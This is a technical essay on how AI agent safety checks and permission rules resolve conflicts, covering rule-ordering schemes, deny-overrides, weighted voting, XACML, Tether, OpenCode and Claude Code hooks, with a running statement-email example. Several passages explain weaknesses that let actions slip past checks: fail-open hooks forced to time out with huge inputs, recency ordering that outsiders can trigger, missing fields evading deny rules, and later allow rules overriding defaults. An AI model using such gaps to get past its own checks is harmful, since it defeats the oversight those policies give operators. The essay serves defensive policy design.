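The tutorial's main conflict is much like the statement email. A security team denies `send_email` to every agent, and the support team allows it for its own agent, whose whole job is to email customers. Under "most specific wins", the agent can send email. The security team then writes a rule at agent scope with priority 95, against the support team's 90, and the deny wins. Protecting forty agents this way would take forty rules, and the two teams would again be competing on priority numbers.

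Microsoft chose the opposite principle for merging policy files. There, a team's rule can't override a deny rule of the same name in a parent folder. A company that uses both features could therefore block an exception in one part of the toolkit and permit it in another.

### Specificity in a user study

Specificity may also help people write policies that do what they intend. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2011) tested this with file permissions in *More than skin deep*. Changing the method of resolving conflicts made a statistically significant difference to accuracy in five of their six tasks, with gaps of up to 78 percentage points. Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009) described the design and the results for each task in an earlier paper, *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*.

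The 54 participants were students in technical subjects who had never worked as system administrators. Each played a teaching assistant managing a music department's file server, with roughly 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. The researchers assigned 18 people to each of three combinations:

- a grid that displayed everyone's actual access, with a specificity method
- the same grid, with the method that Windows used
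- the standard Windows interface, with the Windows method

Under the specificity method, a rule about a person overrode a rule about a group, and a rule about a file overrode a rule about its folder. If neither rule was narrower overall, the deny rule applied. Windows also applied a file's rule over its folder's, even if the folder's rule named a particular person. But when two rules differed only in the people they covered, Windows applied the deny rule.

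| Task | Goal | Grid, specificity | Grid, Windows method | Standard Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | Keep his personal access after he joins a denied group | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Kent | End his old personal access after a demotion | 50% | 88% | 78% |
| Lance | Deny him a file that his group may read | 94% | 39% | 0% |
| Adria | Allow her a file in a folder that she may not read | 61% | 83% | 39% |
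| Jana | Give her access although one of her groups lacks it | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo | As for Jana, with another user and file | 72% | 22% | 39% |
| All six | | 70% | 42% | 33% |

The Jana task produced the 78-point gap. Under specificity, a participant could click Jana's square in the grid to create an allow rule for her, and the rule worked. Under the Windows method, that rule had no effect while the group's deny rule remained. The participant had to remove Jana from the group or delete the deny rule, and either change could affect other permissions.

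The Kent task matters more for safety. Kent had personal permission to read and change the gradebook, then lost his job as a teaching assistant and joined a group of students that was denied access. Under the Windows method, the group's deny automatically overrode his old permission. Under specificity, the permission stayed in force unless the participant noticed it, and only half of the participants completed the task correctly. The January permission and the March deny in the billing example have the same structure.

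Reeder and colleagues acknowledged this risk but judged that the gain in usability was probably worth it for many applications, especially with an interface that makes leftover permissions visible. The overall figure of 70% comes from a deliberately balanced set of tasks, in which two favoured each method by default and two favoured neither. The researchers had no data on how often each kind of task comes up in practice, so a company that mostly revokes access might get better results from the Windows method. A short laboratory session also couldn't reproduce the case of an administrator who has forgotten why someone wrote a rule months earlier.

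The study supports using specificity to help one author express one intention. Each participant received a goal and only had to make the rules match it. A company's safety checks have several authors, who may want different outcomes.

### Precedence by authority

When the people who wrote the rules disagree, it matters who had the right to make the exception. Lawyers treat this as a separate question from specificity and have a maxim for each. *Lex specialis derogat legi generali* means that a special law prevails over a general one. *Lex superior derogat legi inferiori* means that a law from a higher authority prevails over one from a lower authority. Courts generally use specificity to choose between laws of equal rank. A town's by-law, even a specific one against gatherings in one particular square, can't override a constitutional right of assembly.

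One arbitration method in Architecting Autonomy, a blog on governing agents, follows the legal principle of "specific statute before general law". When two units claim authority over the same action, the one with the more specific scope governs. The legal comparison supports this only if the two units have equal rank.

A company's global rules usually come from people with more authority than those who configure a single agent, so letting the narrowest rule win lets people with less authority overrule those with more. A better design would let an exception relax a deny rule only if the exception's author had the authority to change the deny rule itself. Any team could still add a stricter rule for its own agents, which Gemini CLI's tiers don't guarantee.

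### An explicit rule about which rule wins

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating each override directly. Its prototype, AgenticRei, can express permissions, prohibitions and obligations, which are the subject of deontic logic, as well as dispensations, which release an agent from an obligation. It also has "meta-policies", rules about rules, which can declare that one named rule takes precedence over another.

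Their main example concerns exports of regulated data. An organization prohibits every agent from exporting such data, but permits the export if the agent presents a credential from a compliance authority that the policy names. A meta-policy gives this permission precedence over the prohibition. AgenticRei handles a request as follows:

1. It reduces the agent's proposed action to a subject, an action and a resource.
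2. It discards any credential whose issuer the policy doesn't trust.
3. It looks for matching rules. Without a valid credential, the prohibition applies and the permission doesn't.
4. With a valid credential, both rules match and the meta-policy makes the permission win.

If no rule permits an action, or the engine fails, the system denies it.

Specificity by inclusion would give the same answer here, because credentialed exports are a subset of all exports of regulated data. But it would also let any other narrower permission override the prohibition, such as one for exports on Tuesdays. The meta-policy gives priority only to the permission it names, and only over the prohibition it names.

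The payments example from Joshi and colleagues shows a further advantage of the explicit statement. One rule prohibits an agent from making high-value payments, and another permits payments that a treasury officer has approved. As written, the permission also covers small approved payments, so neither rule is narrower than the other. Inclusion therefore can't settle the conflict, as with Nixon, but the explicit statement settles it in favour of the approved payment.

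A flat list of allow and deny rules can produce the same decisions as the export policy if a policy author adds "unless the agent has a credential from the compliance authority" to the prohibition. Joshi and colleagues argue that a flat list can't express the policy, which is too strong if they mean its decisions. The advantage of the meta-policy is that it keeps the exception and the override separate from the prohibition, so a reviewer can inspect each of them without working through one long rule.

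The prototype only partly solves the authority problem. It simulates credential checks by matching the issuer's name instead of verifying a cryptographic signature, so a forged credential could pass. Joshi and colleagues also say that designing a formal protocol that lets a subordinate authority extend its parent's rules but not override them remains an unsolved problem. Until such a protocol exists, a team that can edit the policy can write both an exception and the meta-policy that gives it priority. Their examples don't cover conflicts between two rules that no meta-policy links.

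### The statement email under specificity

In the running example, Rule A denies any message containing an account number, and Rule B allows a statement to go to the customer's own verified address. Suppose the company also has the fraud team's rule, which blocks emails about possibly stolen accounts and again has a lower priority number than Rule B.

| Measure | Rule B against Rule A | Rule B against the fraud block |
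|---|---|---|
| Number of conditions | B wins, 3 to 1 | B wins, 3 to 2 |
| Logical inclusion | B wins if every statement contains an account number | No answer |
| Organizational scope | B wins, as a team's rule against the company's | Tie between two teams, so B wins on priority |

Inclusion handles the fraud block best. Most statements don't concern stolen accounts, and most emails about stolen accounts aren't statements, so neither rule falls entirely within the other and B isn't an exception to the block. If the fallback is to deny, the system doesn't send the statement to the thief.

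However, its result against Rule A can change even if the email stays the same. If the company introduces a statement without an account number, B covers a message that A doesn't, so B is no longer narrower than A. The engine then has no winning rule and blocks the original email.

Under the same assumption about statements, Rule B is also narrower than Check C, the filter that masks account numbers. If all customer addresses are outside the company, Rule B is also narrower than Check D, which requires approval for emails to outside addresses. An engine that follows only the most specific rule will therefore send the full statement without masking or approval, even if the billing team only wanted an exception to Rule A.

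An explicit override can be limited to that exception. Suppose the owner of Rule A declares that Rule B takes precedence over it, and the engine still applies every other check. Check C then masks the number, an employee reviews the email under Check D, and the fraud rule still blocks stolen accounts. If the billing team wants customers to receive the unmasked number, it has to ask the owner of Check C for another override.

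## Letting the newest or first-listed rule win

An engine can also settle conflicts by order. Three such methods are easy to confuse, because programmers describe all of them with words like "latest" and "first":

- *Newest facts*: the engine follows the rule that matches the most recently added or changed facts.
- *Newest rule*: the engine follows the rule that somebody wrote or loaded most recently.
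- *List position*: the engine reads the rules in a fixed order and follows the first match or, in some products, the last.

The expert-system language OPS5 uses the first method. Forgy explains that the order in which a programmer enters OPS5 rules makes no difference, but the order in which facts arrive often decides which rule fires. KnowledgeWorks, a rule engine from LispWorks, has separate settings for the age of facts and the loading order of rules, and it can prefer either the earliest or the latest rule loaded.

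"Last match wins" selects the matching rule that appears last in the file, regardless of when it was written. This can look like a preference for the newest rule because people tend to add rules at the end. But if someone inserts a new rule at the top, any matching rule below it will override it.

### How OPS5 compares facts

OPS5 gives every fact a time tag, a number that is higher for newer facts. Changing a fact counts as deleting it and adding a new version, so the changed fact gets a new tag. The default strategy, LEX (for "lexicographic"), then chooses a match in four steps:

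1. Discard any match that has already fired.
2. Sort each match's time tags from highest to lowest and compare the lists place by place. The first higher tag wins. If one list runs out while the tags are still equal, the longer list wins.
3. If two matches are still tied, prefer the rule with more tests in its conditions.
4. If that doesn't separate them, choose arbitrarily.

Suppose a customer-support program holds four facts:

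| Time tag | Fact |
|---|---|
| 2 | Goal: keep a log of searches |
| 4 | Goal: answer the customer |
| 7 | Goal: find the customer's statement |
| 9 | A search has returned a file |

Three rules match, and none has fired yet:

| Rule | Tags in the order of its conditions | Sorted tags |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge: tell the customer that a file has turned up | 4, 9 | 9, 4 |
| Log: record the search and its result | 2, 7, 9 | 9, 7, 2 |
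| Open: check that the file is the right statement | 7, 9 | 9, 7 |

All three lists start with 9, so LEX compares the second numbers. Log and Open have a 7 and Acknowledge has a 4, so LEX eliminates Acknowledge. Log has a third number, 2, and Open has none, so Log fires.

OPS5's other strategy, MEA (for "means-ends analysis"), adds a step after the first. This step compares the facts that match each rule's first condition, and MEA considers the remaining facts only if those tie. Here the first conditions all match goals, with tags 4, 2 and 7, so Open fires. The program carries on looking for the statement instead of pausing to write a log entry, as it does under LEX.

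Other engines use the name LEX but differ in the details. Unlike OPS5, CLIPS's *LEX Strategy* also gives a kind of time tag to conditions that require a fact to be absent. LispWorks describes its version as equivalent to OPS5's, but in its description the list that runs out first wins, so Open would beat Log.

### Why recency suited problem solving

A problem-solving program usually works by splitting a goal into subgoals. A new subgoal has a high time tag, so the rules that work on it come first. When they finish and remove it, the rules for the older goal return to the top. The program behaves as if it had called a subroutine, without an explicit call. Forgy's main reason for recency is that once a program starts a subtask, it is unlikely to switch to matters left over from earlier tasks. UT Austin's *Conflict Resolution*, a page of course notes, calls this a "depth-first" bias, meaning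 the program follows one line of work to its end before it tries another.

The drawback is that results depend on the order in which facts arrive. If the goal of answering the customer had arrived after the goal of finding the statement, tags 4 and 7 would be swapped and LEX would fire Acknowledge. Even the order of two actions inside one rule matters, because OPS5 carries them out in the order written and treats the last fact added as the newest.

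Older facts can also wait indefinitely for a rule to act on them if new facts keep arriving. The early version of OPS that Rychener describes deleted any fact that no rule had reasserted within the last 300 actions, so a waiting fact could disappear before any rule acted on it. Some programmers reasserted old facts to make them count as new.

### Recency in a set of safety checks

The reason for preferring the newest facts doesn't apply to safety checks. The agent has to finish a task, but the checks only have to evaluate the action it has just proposed.

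The method would also pick winners by accident. Every check matches the proposed action, so the choice between them depends on the other facts they use. In the running example, suppose the agent proposes the statement email, and then one lookup records that the message contains an account number and another records that the address is outside the company. If the address lookup finishes last, Check D has the newest fact and an employee decides. If the account-number lookup finishes last, Rule A and Check C share the newest fact. They match the same facts with the same tests, so OPS5 would choose arbitrarily between blocking the email and masking it.

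Outsiders could also influence which rule wins. The newest fact in a classic expert system usually comes from the program's own last action, but in an agent it often comes from a customer's message or a web page. If a thief has taken over an account and can trigger a new verification of its address, that verification becomes the newest fact, so Rule B wins and allows the email.

Safety checks need current facts, such as whether an address is still verified. But the software can replace an outdated fact before the engine compares any rules, so the engine doesn't need to prefer rules that match newer facts.

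### Following the newest rule

The case for letting the newest rule win is that its author had the latest information and could take the earlier rules into account. Lawyers have a maxim for this, *lex posterior derogat legi priori* (a later law prevails over an earlier one).

According to Rychener, early OPS preferred the newer of two rules only if their conditions were identical, and only in programs that added rules to themselves while running. A newer rule with identical conditions is very likely a correction of the older one. OPS5 went further and removed an existing rule when the programmer entered another with the same name. Either approach would be reasonable for safety rules, as long as the person replacing a rule has the authority to do so.

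If the conditions differ, "newest wins" gives the decision to whoever edited last. In the earlier example, the billing team permits emailed statements in January and the security team bans account numbers in March. The ban wins, as security intended, but billing can override it by writing a new permission in April. Edit dates also change for reasons unrelated to policy, so correcting a spelling mistake in the January permission could make it override the ban.

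### What firewalls revealed about ordered lists

Network administrators have decades of experience with ranking rules by list position. A firewall, a device or program that accepts or denies network traffic, usually reads its list of rules from the top and follows the first that matches. *Misconfiguration Management* (2019) notes that most firewalls settle conflicts this way, and that the method introduces new errors.

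Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, defined four ways in which two rules in a list can interact badly:

- *Shadowing*: an earlier rule with the opposite action matches everything that the later rule matches, so the later rule never takes effect.
- *Generalization*: the later rule has the opposite action and matches everything that the earlier rule matches, and more.
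- *Correlation*: the rules have opposite actions, and each matches some traffic that the other doesn't as well as some that both do.
- *Redundancy*: the rules have the same action, and removing one of them would change nothing.

A list of four rules can contain all of these:

| Position | From | To | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any computer | records server | allow |
| 2 | computer 7 | records server | deny |
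| 3 | computer 5 | any server | deny |
| 4 | any computer | any server | deny |

Rule 1 shadows rule 2, so computer 7 can reach the records server even though rule 2 is meant to stop it. Rules 1 and 3 are correlated. Both match traffic from computer 5 to the records server, and that traffic gets through only because rule 1 comes first. Rule 4 is a generalization of rule 1. Rule 3 is redundant because rule 4 denies all traffic that reaches it.

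An administrator could delete rule 3 without changing any decision. But whoever wrote the rule probably wanted to cut computer 5 off from every server, including the records server. Moving rule 3 to the top would do that, and the rule would no longer be redundant. A tool that reports only the redundancy could therefore lead an administrator to delete a rule they should have moved.

Al-Shaer and colleagues classify shadowing and redundancy as errors, but generalization and correlation only as warnings. A generalization is often the normal way to write an exception. They count redundancy as an error mainly because extra rules slow a firewall. That reason is weaker for an agent's checks, where a second check may catch what the first one misses.

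Surveys of working firewalls suggest that people manage such lists badly. Avishai Wool's *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004) found that many corporate rule sets were poorly written and that the more complex ones tended to have more errors. His larger follow-up, *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010), added a second vendor and confirmed both findings. Wool looked mainly for risky permissions, not shadowed rules, so the surveys don't show that first match caused the errors.

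### TanStack AI: the first decision wins

TanStack AI, a library for building agents, applies the first-match principle to code. Its official documentation, *Middleware*, explains that middleware run in list order and that the hook before a tool call stops at the first one that returns a decision. *TanStack AI Just Got Middleware* (Tuzlak, 2026) describes three possible decisions: change the tool's arguments, skip the tool and supply a substitute result, or abort the whole run. If a middleware returns nothing, the next one runs.

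Once a check changes the arguments, therefore, no later check or rule runs. If Check C comes first and masks the account number, neither Rule A nor Check D runs, and the masked email goes out without an employee's approval. Two checks that rewrite arguments also can't both take effect in this hook, even if one masks account numbers and the other masks phone numbers.

In TanStack AI, as with LangChain's before- and after-hooks, a permission such as Rule B would normally return nothing, so a later Rule A could still block the email. A developer could prevent that by having Rule B return the arguments unchanged. TanStack AI would treat this as a decision and skip every later check, although the code would look like a harmless edit.

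Developers can avoid most of these problems by listing middleware that can only abort calls ahead of any that can rewrite or skip them. Tuzlak does this in a sample list, placing a guard against dangerous tools before a cache that can skip calls. TanStack AI doesn't enforce this order, so anyone who adds a rewriting check at the top will break it.

### OpenCode: the last match wins

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, reads its permission rules the other way. According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, the official documentation for version 2, the last matching rule decides. Its main example has four rules for shell commands, three of them about the version-control program Git:

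1. any command: ask
2. `git status`: allow
3. `git diff`: allow
4. `git push`: deny

Under last match, the broad rule goes first and its exceptions follow. A first-match tool given the same list would ask about every command, because rule 1 matches them all. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because if someone copies a first-match list that ends with "allow everything else" into OpenCode, the last line overrides every deny above it.

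OpenCode's list starts with built-in defaults, with global rules later and the rules for a particular agent last. An agent's rule can therefore relax a global deny. In an example from the version 1 edition of OpenCode's *Permissions*, the global rules deny `git commit`, and one agent's rules change that to "ask".

A rule that looks cautious can also loosen a restriction. Suppose the global rules deny `git push`, and someone adds a rule that one agent must ask before running any shell command. The new rule is now the last match for `git push`, so OpenCode asks the user to approve a command it used to block.

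The built-in defaults are just as easy to override by accident. They allow everything, except that OpenCode prompts the user before reading `.env` files, which often contain passwords and keys, and variants such as `.env.local`. One sample in the documentation allows all reads and then denies files ending in `.env`. The deny rule doesn't match `.env.local`, but the allow rule does, and it overrides the built-in prompt because it comes later. An agent with only the default rules and this sample could therefore read `.env.local` without asking, even though the sample appears to make the policy stricter.

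OpenCode doesn't rely on position for everything. If a patch changes several files, one denied file blocks the whole patch. A user's saved "allow always" approval never overrides a configured deny. Organizations can also write separate policies that OpenCode applies after all other rules. These policies can only turn "allow" or "ask" into "deny".

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies the first rule that matches, but it checks all the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. An allow rule therefore can't override a deny rule by appearing above it in a file.

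### What an author must know to add one rule

Let Mᵢ be the set of events that rule i matches. Under first match, the rule at position k decides only the events that no earlier rule has matched:

Dₖ = Mₖ \ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … ∪ Mₖ₋₁)

Under first match, someone adding a rule has to know the earlier rules to work out which events the new rule will decide. They also have to know the later rules, because those will no longer decide these events. Under last match, the roles of the earlier and later rules are reversed. Either way, they need the complete list after the software has merged every source, as the `.env.local` example shows.

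Al-Shaer and colleagues observe that adding or changing a rule gets significantly harder as a list grows, and that a large network may have hundreds of rules written by different administrators. An agent's list may be shorter, but its conditions are often harder to compare. Software can calculate whether one range of network addresses contains another, but it can't as easily determine whether "messages about disputed charges" includes "complaints about fees".

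Two kinds of rule can be added with less knowledge of the existing list. The first is a deny, which can't let through anything the list used to block, wherever it is placed. However, it is certain to take effect only at the winning end of the list (the top under first match, the bottom under last match), and it may break an exception that people rely on. The second is an allow at the losing end, which affects only events that no other rule matches. Anywhere else, a new allow can override an existing deny or "ask", and a new "ask" can override an existing deny.

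### The statement email in an ordered list

The four checks in the running example give different results depending on their order and how the software interprets that order. The table assumes that every statement contains an account number.

| Method and order | Check that decides | What happens to the email |
|---|---|---|
| First match: A, B, C, D | A | The system blocks it |
| First match: B, A, C, D | B | The customer gets the full statement |
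| Last match: A, B, C, D | D | The customer gets the full statement if an employee agrees |
| Newest rule, with B written last | B | The customer gets the full statement |
| TanStack AI's tool-call hook: C, A, D | C | The customer gets a masked statement, and nobody reviews it |

In the first list, Rule A shadows both Rule B and Check C. Moving Rule B to the top stops Rule A from shadowing it, and Rule A becomes an ordinary generalization of Rule B. Reordering can't resolve the conflict between Rule A and Check C, because they apply to exactly the same messages and whichever comes first prevents the other from ever taking effect.

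The fraud team's block on emails about possibly stolen accounts is correlated with Rule B, so their order decides whether a thief gets the statement. A sensible first-match list would put the fraud block first, then Rule B, then Rule A. Customers would get their statements unless someone may have stolen the account, and the system would block account numbers in all other messages. To write that list, the billing team would have to know that the fraud rule exists.

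## Letting the strictest verdict win

In an ordered list, a new rule can change the effect of the rules around it, so its author has to read them all. If the system always follows the strictest verdict, a team can add a ban without reading the other rules, because none of them can cancel it. Engineers who build access control software, which decides who may open which file or record, call this method deny-overrides. Its main drawback is that exceptions are harder to make.

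### Ranking the verdicts

A designer first has to rank the verdicts by strictness. For the five verdicts that a check can return, a natural ranking is

no opinion < allow < rewrite < ask a person < deny

The combined verdict is the highest one that any check returns:

V = max(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

If Rule B returns "allow", Check D returns "ask a person" and Rule A returns "deny", the strictest verdict is "deny", so the system blocks the email.

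Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, uses a similar ranking for checks that run before an agent acts: admit, substitute, degrade, escalate, block. The first three let some version of the action run, and the last two hold it. Besanson treats this division as more important for safety than the finer ranking.

As long as no check rewrites the action, taking the maximum has three useful properties:

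- *Order doesn't matter*, because max(x, y) = max(y, x), and the same holds for longer lists.
- *Repetition doesn't matter*, because max(x, x) = x.
- *Adding a check never loosens the result*, because max(V, v) is at least as strict as V.

Besanson proves all three and also confirmed them with a program that ran 17,151 individual tests on the five verdicts.

The algebra assumes that every check judges the same email. If Check C masks the account number first, Rule A judges the masked email and may return a different verdict. The second property applies to repeated verdicts, not repeated calls. A model judge whose answers vary may allow an email on the first call and deny it on the second, so calling it twice can make the result stricter.

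Ranking "rewrite" below "ask a person" is questionable, because neither verdict is stricter in every respect. Check C masks the account number, but an employee who approves the email under Check D releases it in full. A system that keeps only the strictest verdict therefore loses the mask. It can avoid this by splitting each verdict into a decision (allow, ask or deny) and a list of required edits, then taking the strictest decision and keeping every edit. For Checks C and D, the system would mask the account number and hold the email for approval.

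### XACML's combining rules

XACML is a standard language for access-control policies, published by the industry body OASIS. A rule in XACML returns permit, deny, "not applicable" or "indeterminate", which signals an error. The policy's author chooses how to combine the results. The table shows five of the available methods applied to two rules.

| What the rules return, in list order | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny |
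|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| permit, deny | deny | permit | permit | permit | deny |
| deny, permit | deny | permit | deny | permit | deny |
| permit, not applicable | permit | permit | permit | permit | permit |
| not applicable, not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | deny | permit |

Only first-applicable gives different answers in the first two rows, because it is the only one of the five methods that depends on order. Under deny-unless-permit, one permit overrides any number of denies, even though the name sounds cautious. According to Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm*, a software vendor's documentation page, the last two methods always return either permit or deny.

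Order can still affect what else the system does when it enforces a decision. An XACML rule can carry obligations, which are tasks for the system to perform at that point. Under deny-overrides, as OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013) defines it, the engine may evaluate the rules in any order and stops at the first deny. Suppose two rules deny an email and only one carries an obligation to alert the fraud team. The system blocks the email either way, but it sends the alert only if it evaluates that rule first. A variant, ordered-deny-overrides, makes the engine follow the listed order, so at least the same rule supplies the obligations every time.

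### Cedar and Tether

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon, has a single combining rule. It permits a request only if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. This amounts to deny-overrides with a default of deny.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give a formal version for agents that run commands on a computer. Their engine runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, infers which files and websites the command uses, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows them. Each rule returns allow, deny or no decision. The policy then returns

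- deny, if any matching rule denies
- allow, if at least one rule matches and none denies
- the default, if no rule matches

A policy's author can set the default to allow or deny, and can build on other policies with two keywords. `require` names a policy that must also allow the action. `grant` names a policy that can relax the default, but only when no local rule matches.

Sistla and colleagues proved several properties of this design in Lean, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs. Changing the order of the rules never changes a decision. Adding an allow rule never cancels a local deny, and nothing else in the policy can bypass a required policy's deny.

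These guarantees are slightly weaker than "adding a rule never loosens the result". If the default is deny, the system blocks an email that no rule covers, and adding an allow rule lets it through. Besanson's stronger result avoids this case because every check in that model must return a verdict, so the system never needs a default.

### What authors can rely on

In *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006) propose properties that should make policies easier to reason about. They apply these properties to a simplified XACML with the deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable combining algorithms.

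The first two properties are that every request gets a decision (totality) and never more than one (determinism). The third, independent composition, means that the overall decision depends only on the request and what each part of the policy decides by itself. A reader can then work out what each part would do with a particular email and combine the results. All three combining methods have these properties, but deny-overrides makes them more useful to someone writing a ban. If the fraud team tests its block alone and it denies an email, the whole policy will too. Under first-applicable, the team would also need to know which rules come earlier.

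Tschantz and Krishnamurthi call a method monotonic if adding a rule never turns a permission into a refusal. Permit-overrides is monotonic in this sense, but deny-overrides isn't. Sistla and colleagues use the same word for almost the opposite guarantee, that once a rule denies an action, adding rules never permits it. The second guarantee matters more for safety checks, because a wrongly sent email is usually harder to undo than a wrongly blocked one. First-applicable gives neither guarantee, since a new rule at the top can change a decision in either direction.

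Deny-overrides makes permissions harder to verify. A reader can confirm that the system will block an email by finding one deny, but has to check every rule to confirm that the system will send it.

A language has the last property, safety, if leaving facts out of a request never gains access that the complete request wouldn't get. The simplified XACML fails this test. In one example, a policy lets everyone except doctors use a log, but a doctor gets access if the request omits their role. Deny-overrides doesn't help, because the deny rule never matches. Microsoft's draft specification for its Agent Governance Toolkit has the same weakness. If a rule's condition refers to a missing field, the engine must treat the condition as false rather than raise an error. If an agent's software fails to record that an email contains an account number, the agent can therefore get past a rule like Rule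 A.

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi suggest that a safe variant of XACML could drop deny rules and use only permits. Rule A would then permit messages that a filter has confirmed contain no account numbers, and a missing filter result would block the email. They also acknowledge that only user studies can show whether their properties help people understand policies.

### Claude Code's hooks and permission rules

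Claude Code combines verdicts from hooks by strictness. A user or company can attach several hooks to the moment before a tool call. As Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* explains, Claude Code runs all the matching hooks in parallel, waits for them to finish and applies the most restrictive answer. The ranking is

allow < ask < defer < deny

"Defer" pauses the run so that the program controlling Claude Code can collect an answer and resume later. It works only in non-interactive sessions, and only when the model makes a single tool call.

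A hook can also return no decision. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook that finishes successfully without output leaves the call to the normal permission process, while an "allow" skips the confirmation that the user would otherwise get. An "allow" still can't override an explicit deny or ask rule in the settings. A hook's "deny" blocks the call in every permission mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

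Hooks can therefore add restrictions to the permission rules but can't remove any. Claude Code also merges hooks from different settings files, so a project's hooks run in addition to the company's. Developers don't need to check whether a hook they add to a project weakens a company ban.

The one documented exception is a "mod", a plugin whose functions run inside Claude Code itself. A mod can approve a call that a hook has blocked, but only if the machine has no company-managed settings and the session does not use a Team or Enterprise login. A company that relies on hooks to enforce a ban should therefore check that its managed settings reach every machine.

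### Weighted voting

A system can instead give each check a weight and add up their scores, so that several approvals may outweigh one objection. Suppose check i returns a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, where 0 means that it vetoes the action. The system allows the action if the weighted total reaches a threshold τ:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ τ

If check j vetoes an action, the total score can't exceed the sum of the other checks' weights. The largest such sum, L*, is the total of all the weights minus the smallest one. Besanson shows that approvals can outweigh a veto exactly when the threshold τ is at most L*. In that case, an action passes if the check with the smallest weight vetoes it and all the others give it full scores.

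With three checks of weight 1, L* is 2. If the threshold is 2, two full approvals are enough to pass the action despite the third check's veto. Raising the threshold to 2.5 lets any check veto the action, because two approvals are no longer enough. An earlier draft of Besanson's paper claimed that weighted scores of this kind always allow vetoes to be overridden, but a reviewer refuted this with the 2.5 example.

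A company can set the threshold high enough to protect vetoes, but adding another safety check can remove that protection. If the company adds a fourth check of weight 1 and leaves the threshold at 2.5, L* rises to 3, and three approvals can outvote a veto. Registering an existing check twice has the same effect. The high threshold also blocks some actions that no check vetoed, such as one that gets 0.8 from each of three checks, for a total of 2.4.

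Besanson tested weighted scoring with 264 combinations of weights and thresholds, using three checks with five possible verdicts each. At least one check holds the action in 98 of the 125 possible sets of verdicts. The worst combination let the action through in 48 of those 98 cases, while following the strictest verdict never does. This is a count of possible cases, so it doesn't indicate how often real systems would make the mistake.

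Scores are still useful when several imperfect checks measure the same thing. If three model judges each estimate the probability that an email is fraudulent, averaging their estimates may well be more accurate than blocking the email whenever one estimate is high. But a low fraud score is no reason to ignore a privacy rule. A sensible arrangement is to average the judges' estimates into a single fraud check, then follow the strictest verdict among all the checks, including the privacy rule.

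### Making exceptions

The main objection to following the strictest verdict is that it makes legitimate exceptions impossible. As long as Rule A denies the statement email, Rule B cannot allow it, however carefully B is written, because a "deny" always overrides an "allow".

The objection matters in practice. In the file-permission study by Reeder and colleagues, most participants failed to make such an exception when a group's deny overrode a personal allow. If employees can't make a small exception, some will remove the whole ban, and the company will have less protection than a looser combining rule would have given.

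The simplest remedy is to narrow the deny rule. Rule A's owner can rewrite it to deny account numbers except in statements going to the customer's own verified address. In a sample policy from Sistla and colleagues, a rule against uploading confidential data similarly includes a list of approved destinations in its condition. This leaves the decision to the person responsible for the ban, who can judge whether the exception is safe. However, the rule gets longer with each exception, and that person has to handle every request for one.

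A company can also grant the exception by changing the facts that the deny rule uses. Suppose the billing system labels each statement as cleared for the account holder, and Rule A applies only to account numbers without such a label. The owner of Rule A edits it once, and the billing system grants each later exception by adding a label. Researchers on information flow call this declassification. Sistla and colleagues left it out of their engine because their test policy didn't need it, but they say it would be easy to add. The labels also become a target for attackers, since anyone who can add one can get around the ban.

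Tschantz and Krishnamurthi's account of policy languages describes another option in XACML, which is to use different combining methods at different layers of a policy. A company could put Rules A and B in a group that uses permit-overrides, then combine that group with everything else under deny-overrides. Rule B would then override Rule A but not the fraud team's block. Whoever creates the group needs authority over Rule A, because the grouping weakens it.

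An agent can still do most of its work under strict policies. Sistla and colleagues combined four required policies with about two dozen rules and tested them on recorded runs from two coding benchmarks. The combined policy blocked every attack within the engine's scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The scope excludes runs with activity the engine can't trace and attacks that depend only on meaning. One research team wrote all the rules, so the results don't show how well the method works when teams with different aims write them separately.

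### When a check returns nothing

Following the strictest verdict is simple only when every check returns a verdict. If a check crashes or times out, the pipeline can fail open, which treats the missing verdict as "no opinion", or fail closed, which treats it as "deny".

OASIS handles errors according to what the failed rule could have returned. Suppose one rule permits a request and another fails. Under deny-overrides, the result is still permit if the failed rule could only have permitted the request. If it could have denied the request, the result is an error, and the enforcing software has to choose what to do. Permit-unless-deny hides this uncertainty by returning permit when a deny rule fails, unless another rule denies the request.

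The same principle works well for agents, so a missing verdict should count as the strictest one the check could have returned. The system can ignore a crash in Rule B, which can only allow, but should block the email if Rule A crashes. Check C is harder because the system can't apply a rewrite it never received, so the system should block the email or ask a person.

Anthropic's Claude Code fails open for most hook failures. If a command hook times out before a tool call, Claude Code discards the hook's output and the call continues through the normal permission process. The same happens if the script's path contains a typo or the script exits with code 1, the usual Unix code for failure. Only exit code 2 means "deny". This default suits hooks that format code or send notifications, but it is dangerous for a security check, particularly if an attacker can make the check time out with a huge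 input.

Since version 2.1.295, a developer can make a command or HTTP hook fail closed by setting `onFailure` to `"block"`. Callback hooks in Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, already block the call when they time out. On a Windows computer without Git Bash, a failed command hook can block the call even without the `onFailure` setting. Installing Git for Windows later may make the same hook fail open, even though the policy hasn't changed.

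Microsoft's draft contains conflicting instructions for failures in outside policy engines, which the toolkit consults when no local rule matches. Section 14.3 requires the toolkit to skip an outside engine that returns an error and try the next. If they all return errors, the toolkit applies the default action, which is "allow" unless the author changes it. But Section 16.1 requires the toolkit to deny the action when it has an error communicating with an outside engine.

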